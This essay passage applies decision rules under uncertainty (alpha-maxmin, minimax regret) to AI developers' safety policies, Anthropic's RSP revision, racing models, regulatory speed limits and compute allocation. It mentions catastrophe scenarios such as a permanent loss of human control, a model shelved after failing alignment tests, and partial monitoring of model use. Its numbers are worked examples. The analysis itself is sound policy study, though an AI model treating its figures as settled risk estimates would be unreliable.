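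Planners can reduce such surprises by testing the plan more widely beforehand. Farber describes Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organisation RAND. Analysts run a policy through hundreds or hundreds of thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions under which it fails and redesign it. But analysts can only simulate futures that their models can produce. Farber adds that when two models disagree completely, the truth may resemble neither.

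The record should therefore allow exceptions, but an official who just dislikes the planned response could exploit them. One safeguard is to require the official to name the event that the record left out and explain how it changes the range or the utilities. Someone with no stake in the decision should then confirm that the original list didn't cover it. This test would allow an exception for the burst main but not for a new worry about seepage.

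The record should also state what to do while people investigate. For the dam, this might mean setting a deadline for a new decision and lowering the water to half full until then, since the operator can refill it later. The deadline matters because, as OMB's 2003 circular warned, delay also has costs. If there is no time to investigate, the person on duty needs the authority to act and write down the reason afterwards.

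## AI developers: training and release under changing risk estimates

As far as outsiders can tell, no AI developer uses a stated α to decide what to train or release. The closest published work is about regulators. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for the policy that does best in the worst case when a regulator doesn't know what an AI firm is learning. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks which promises a regulator can keep without knowing how well safety research works. Neither uses an α between 0 and 1. Developers don't describe their policies in terms of ranges, α or reversals, so applying those terms to them, as the next few pages do, is an outsider's interpretation.

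### Safety policies as staged plans

A developer's safety policy is often structured as a decision tree. It sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, requires tests for that capability, and states what the company must do if a model has it. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

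The test is a circle in the tree, and the choice to continue, add safeguards or stop is the square that follows it. Checking for reversals requires a range of probabilities, an α, utilities and an updating rule, as well as a list of thresholds and safeguards. With only the list, an outsider can compare what a company does with what its policy said, but can't work out whether its way of deciding was bound to reverse.

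### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy matched each level of capability with a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. It called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

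Anthropic allowed an exception, which it later broadened. In the first version, it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. In the second version, it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It said it would then press the US government to regulate.

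On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer implies that the company will pause development. Anthropic still promises some safeguards whatever its competitors do, including the ASL-3 protections it already had against chemical and biological misuse. Stricter measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy set strict future safeguards that Anthropic could relax if competitors had weaker ones. The new policy sets weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, though it says the goals are not "hard commitments".

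Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. It argues that if it stopped alone, less careful companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also says the old policy gave it an incentive not to recognise danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force a pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had wanted the change for about a year. He attributes it mainly to flaws in the old design, and denies that it was a response to dangerous current models or to a recent loss of hope for regulation. He thinks that protecting models against theft by states might have required Anthropic to pause for years. If Anthropic had paused alone, the pause might also have looked like a false alarm, because the company could not have shown convincingly that its models were dangerous.

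Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny that a frank Risk Report will not. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without becoming more open, and they report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the commitment was binding. They came to view the policy more favourably as they studied it, particularly because they think the Risk Reports and the list of goals make the company more transparent. They were less worried than others about losing the pause commitment, since they had already thought a pause unlikely. They would rather a company admit its constraints than maintain a promise it won't carry out.

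### Four questions about a changed plan

A company can revise its policy without reversing in the sense used here. Four questions help to tell the difference:

1. Had the plan foreseen this situation?
2. Did evidence change the risk estimate?
3. Did competitors' behaviour change the payoffs?
4. Did the weight on the worst case change?

When a developer departs from its plan, the decision rule is at fault only if the plan covered the situation and neither the payoffs nor α changed. New evidence alone does not excuse the departure if the plan already specified how to respond to it.

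For Anthropic, the answer to the first question depends on which version counts as the plan. The second version allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. The 2023 version allowed for an emergency but not for ordinary competition. Since rivalry between developers was already expected in 2023, a critic can fairly argue that the original plan covered this situation and required a pause. But Anthropic did not use the exception. By Karnofsky's account, it rewrote the policy before any model had reached a level that would have forced a pause, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

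Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The company had learned that tests could leave it in this position for a long time, which its original policy had not allowed for. This is evidence about the accuracy of the tests, and it can justify a new plan even if the range of risk estimates stays the same, as it apparently did here.

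The third question concerns Anthropic's main argument. The example of the developer with an untested model shows how much this argument can matter. After a warning, the probability that her model is dangerous lies between 0 and 0.5. Releasing it has utility 30 if it is safe and −70 if it is dangerous, and the example has so far assumed that shelving it has utility 0. Now suppose that if she shelves it, a rival may release an equally dangerous model. The rival's release would have utility −70 for her if the model is dangerous and 0 if it is safe.

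- If the rival will not release, she shelves when α is above 0.6.
- If the rival has an even chance of releasing, she shelves only when α is above about 0.92.
- If the rival is certain to release, she releases whatever her α.

A developer can therefore abandon her plan because her expectations of rivals have changed, even if she is as cautious as before and thinks her own model just as dangerous. This explanation requires the payoffs to have changed since she made the plan. Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation had been known for some time, which weakens the explanation for the timing of the revision, though not for the revision itself.

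Nobody outside the company can observe its α. Karnofsky favours getting as much risk reduction as possible for a given cost to the business. That could reflect a lower weight on the worst case, or just a belief that rigid promises reduce risk less than people think. Both can lead to the same choices. A developer with α = 0.65 who shelves a model after a warning would release it if her α fell to 0.5, or if her α stayed at 0.65 and she lowered the top of her range from 0.5 to 0.4.

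The strongest argument for Anthropic is that its commitment had always been conditional, and that it learned that pausing alone would be more damaging and less effective than it had hoped. Critics can best argue that it had foreseen competition, let people rely on its promise, and withdrew the promise as the sacrifices needed to keep it drew nearer. The public record fits a change of belief about what a lone pause would achieve at least as well as it fits a lower α. That record doesn't establish a reversal, but it doesn't rule one out either, because Anthropic never published the payoffs and probabilities behind the original commitment.

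### When rivals share the catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formal version of the argument from competition. Two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence, which could do any human cognitive task. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

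Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe loss D appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region" because players in it deploy even though they expect a loss.

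For example, suppose I = 10, π = 0.7 and D = 1,000. Players deploy if the prize is worth more than about 14, but it would have to be worth about 443 to justify the risk. If D were 10,000, they would still deploy for any prize above about 14, but it would have to be worth 4,300 to justify the risk.

A player who follows the α-maxmin rule would do little better. If π could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, a low π is the worst case for both leader and follower, so D still cancels out. The player deploys when the prize is above 14 if α = 1/2, and above 20 if α = 1. The player is more cautious at α = 1 only because the rule then assumes a lower chance of winning the prize.

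The race gets worse when a player believes her own system is safer than her rival's. If she thinks hers would be safe with probability 0.7 and her rival's with probability 0.6, deploying first reduces her expected loss by (0.7 − 0.6) × 1,000 = 100. This is ten times the cost of deploying, so she would deploy even without a prize. Tan calls this reduction the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the player who most fears a catastrophe has the strongest reason to hurry.

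Tan suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment or having them share the prize. In the first example, though, the follower would need about 49% of the prize to close the gap completely.

These results assume that if one player waits, the other deploys with the same chance of catastrophe. Tan points out that in a nuclear standoff, holding fire can preserve peace, so a larger catastrophe makes a first strike less attractive. Tan also discusses an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the race has not yet begun and mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from misalignment would exceed the first mover's potential gain.

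*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also finds that pausing is a state's best response when the risk of catastrophe is above that state's threshold. States in the model choose between racing and safety, and can regard ruin as worse than losing to a rival. The model sets the risk at 15%, higher than the 5% that experts often give for extinction, because it also includes outcomes such as a permanent loss of human control.

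The models give different results for what a single pause can achieve. A developer that says others would go ahead anyway should therefore estimate how much its own pause would lower the total risk, and include that estimate in its plan. The last row of the invented example, where no α is high enough, applies only if the estimated reduction is zero.

### Commitment from outside

Williams and Freund consider three things Anthropic could have done: keep the commitment and actually pause, keep it and then use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, which resembles sophisticated choice because the company plans around what it expects to do. But a sophisticated chooser also looks for someone who can bind her. Williams and Freund make the related criticism that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it thinks only regulation can solve the problem.

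In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that governments be able to block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. A company that accepted these rules would give up time and freedom. In return, the rules would bind its own later choices and, unlike a private promise, its rivals.

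Government rules, like the body that could block the developer's release, help only if they still hold after a warning. A company can dismiss its own board more easily than it can dismiss a government, but a government can change its rules, as the US did with its guidance on regulatory analysis.

Reuters (September 2026), in "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A staged plan requires this sequence of threshold, test and response, and here the company reached the point where it had to choose. But this is weak evidence that OpenAI is resolute. If managers also preferred to hold the model back once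 they saw the results, they had no contrary preference to overcome. Shelving one model is also a much smaller sacrifice than stopping all development while rivals continue.

Some rules need no commitment, because the regulator will still want to follow them later. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that can't be scaled back down. Both the firm and the regulator learn about the technology's dangers through its use and as time passes, but the firm may know more. The firm may also care less about the harm or gain more from success. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants, and chooses the rule with the best worst-case result.

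A regulator can control deployment with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale that changes as the regulator learns. It sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself. Suppose it puts the chance of harm at 0.2. Deployment has a utility of 30 a year if the technology is safe and −70 a year if it isn't, and one year of waiting will reveal which. Over two years, without discounting, deploying in both years has an expected utility of 20. Waiting a year, then deploying only if the technology is safe, has an expected utility of 0.8 × 30 = 24. The cap is therefore zero this year and rises next year if the technology proves safe. Without the cap, a firm that bore only a tenth of the harm would deploy at once, because it would expect a utility of 45.2 from deploying now and 24 from waiting.

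If the firm knows no more than the regulator, it scales up to the cap and the regulator gets its 24. If the firm goes slower, it must have seen evidence of harm serious enough to worry even a firm that cares less about harm than the regulator does. Going slower is then better for the regulator too, so the regulator is guaranteed at least 24.

Other rules can give the same guarantee, but a regulator may later want to abandon them. The firm may stop or continue just to influence the next rule. The regulator may also learn enough to rule out the case that justified its original rule, or lose its reason to follow through on it once the technology has grown. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if there are finitely many possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives this guarantee and avoids all three problems.

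The theorem does not show that the α-maxmin rule stays consistent. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator considers the worst case for the firm's knowledge and motives, but assigns a single probability to the technology being harmful. It chooses the cap by expected utility, so it does not reverse itself. A regulator that set the cap using an α and a range of probabilities could still reverse itself after a warning, as the developer does.

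### Promising both a risk ceiling and a deadline

Some commitments fail because no plan could keep them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed capping the existential risk that each leading company may run, for example at 1% a month. It also estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk below a cap and to delay development by no more than a year.

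Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Project thinks this period would last 18 months at full speed. A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. The regulator must commit before finding out how productive this research is.

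The ceiling in Gan's main scenario is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as their combined ceiling allows, so the danger has to halve about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan infers from the AI Futures Project's forecasts, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If research is less than about 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan estimates, no policy can keep both promises.

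Gan then describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of that level. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research that would have used half of its computing power now uses only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below Gan's estimate, a shorter version with 7.5 months of initial safety research would reduce customers' loss to 4.1%.

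The promise holds for every productivity in the regulator's set, so the lowest one determines what the regulator can offer. If that value can be arbitrarily close to zero, the regulator can't guarantee this ceiling. One extreme value included without evidence can therefore undermine the plan. Similarly, some developers kept releasing after any number of warnings because their prior gave danger zero probability.

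Suppose the regulator makes both promises anyway, and research turns out to be half as productive as Gan estimates. In Gan's simulation, keeping to the ceiling would then take 25 months of delay, or 52 months if research were a quarter as productive as estimated. The regulator would have to break one promise even if its α and its preferences never changed, so it would do better to say in advance which one it would break.

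By contrast, rules that set how a laboratory divides its computing power fix the dates and let the risk vary. Gan finds that reserving minimum shares of that power for customers and safety research would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, because the laboratory would spend longer operating dangerous models.

The figures rest on one set of judgments, and other forecasters put the chance of catastrophe far below 75%. The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule, that someone can measure the monthly risk, and that the danger ends when the final AI model arrives. The arithmetic of the two promises seems more reliable than the percentages. Gan notes that lowering the full-speed risk and the ceiling together leaves the productivity limits unchanged.

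### Minimax regret and the division of computing power

A second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), uses a different rule, minimax regret, for the same kind of uncertainty. Minimax regret means working out how far each option falls short of the best one in every possible state of the world, then choosing the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Savage proposed it in 1951 as a less pessimistic alternative to maximin, according to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025).

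This rule can reverse too. Applied to the developer with the untested model, it gives these shortfalls at the two ends of her range:

| Option | Shortfall at the bottom of the range | Shortfall at the top | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: shelve on a warning | 3 | 0 | **3** |
| At the start: release regardless | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| After a warning: shelve | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| After a warning: release | 0 | 20 | **20** |

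The developer plans to shelve the model if she receives a warning, but when the warning comes she releases it. She does the same under the α-maxmin rule with α = 1/2.

Gan's regulator avoids a reversal by committing to one constant division of computing power before it knows how safety research works. It considers 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, whether it speeds up capability research, and whether the danger continues after development ends. The regulator limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would have received during the development period.

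In the ten cases where safety research does not speed up capabilities, committing early barely raises the chance of catastrophe. Under the chosen rule, that chance is within 0.15 percentage points of its level under the best constant rule Gan tested for that case. This is because customers' losses and the delay don't depend on how productive safety research is, so the regulator knows in advance which rules keep both acceptable, and the ranking of those rules hardly changes.

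The other three cases are different. If safety research also speeds up capabilities, customers lose less under a given rule, so a regulator who knew this would choose more safety. When customers can use all the computing power freed at the end of development, not knowing this leads to a loss of up to 5.9 percentage points. The regulator could remove that loss by finding out whether safety research has this side effect, but finding out whether the research is unproductive would not change it.

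This helps identify which evidence to seek, but a rule with small regret can still lead to a terrible outcome. The rule chosen for that case leaves a 99.25% chance of catastrophe if the danger continues after development ends. Its regret is small because the other affordable rules do almost as badly. The finding also covers only constant rules, so it doesn't show what a regulator would gain by adjusting the division as evidence arrived.

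### Stating a range nobody can measure

All of these rules need someone to say what is possible. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that experts stop summarising the risk of an AI catastrophe in a single probability and instead give three numbers that add up to 1: how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, how strong the evidence is that it won't, and how much ignorance remains.

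Lohn's example is a six-sided die on which someone has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Lohn calls the known share of starred faces, 1/6, the Belief in a star. The Plausibility of a star is 4/6, because the three unseen faces could also have stars. A person who judged only from the faces seen would give a probability of 1/3.

In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.25, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. Lohn shows that 0.25 could describe very different states of knowledge. It could mean evidence of 0.25 for a catastrophe and 0.75 against, with nothing unknown. It could also mean 0.001 for and 0.003 against, with 0.996 unknown. In both cases, a quarter of the available evidence supports a catastrophe.

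The distinction could decide whether a developer releases a model. Suppose the developer with α = 1/2 receives one of these two assessments of her own model and uses Belief and Plausibility as the ends of her range. With no ignorance, the range is the single number 0.25 and releasing scores 5. With almost complete ignorance, the range runs from 0.001 to 0.997 and releasing scores −19.9. If the expert had reported only the 0.25, the developer would have released the model in both cases.

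The three numbers would also have fit Anthropic's situation in 2025, when it could not show whether a risk was low or high. A policy based only on whether a model has crossed a threshold cannot express that uncertainty. But Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always limits on a probability, especially after an analyst combines the judgments of experts who disagree. A developer should therefore check that the two values are valid limits before using them in the α-maxmin rule.

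Dominitz and Manski address how wide the range should be. They explain that which states people treat as possible can change the decision even when the rule and the utilities stay the same. People can leave out states without good grounds, which Manski calls "incredible certitude", or include so many that they ignore what they credibly know. The paper is mainly about missing data, which they argue current machine-learning systems are not on course to handle better than people do. It does not model decisions to release AI.

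More evidence of the same kind may not narrow the range. In one US election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about those who did not respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Polling more people with the same response rate would not have narrowed that range.

A developer who monitors only some uses of a model has the same problem. If she can see 60% of them and finds that 0.1% of those are harmful, the overall rate of harmful use could be anywhere from 0.06% to 40.06%. Watching for another year won't narrow that range unless she learns something about the other 40%.
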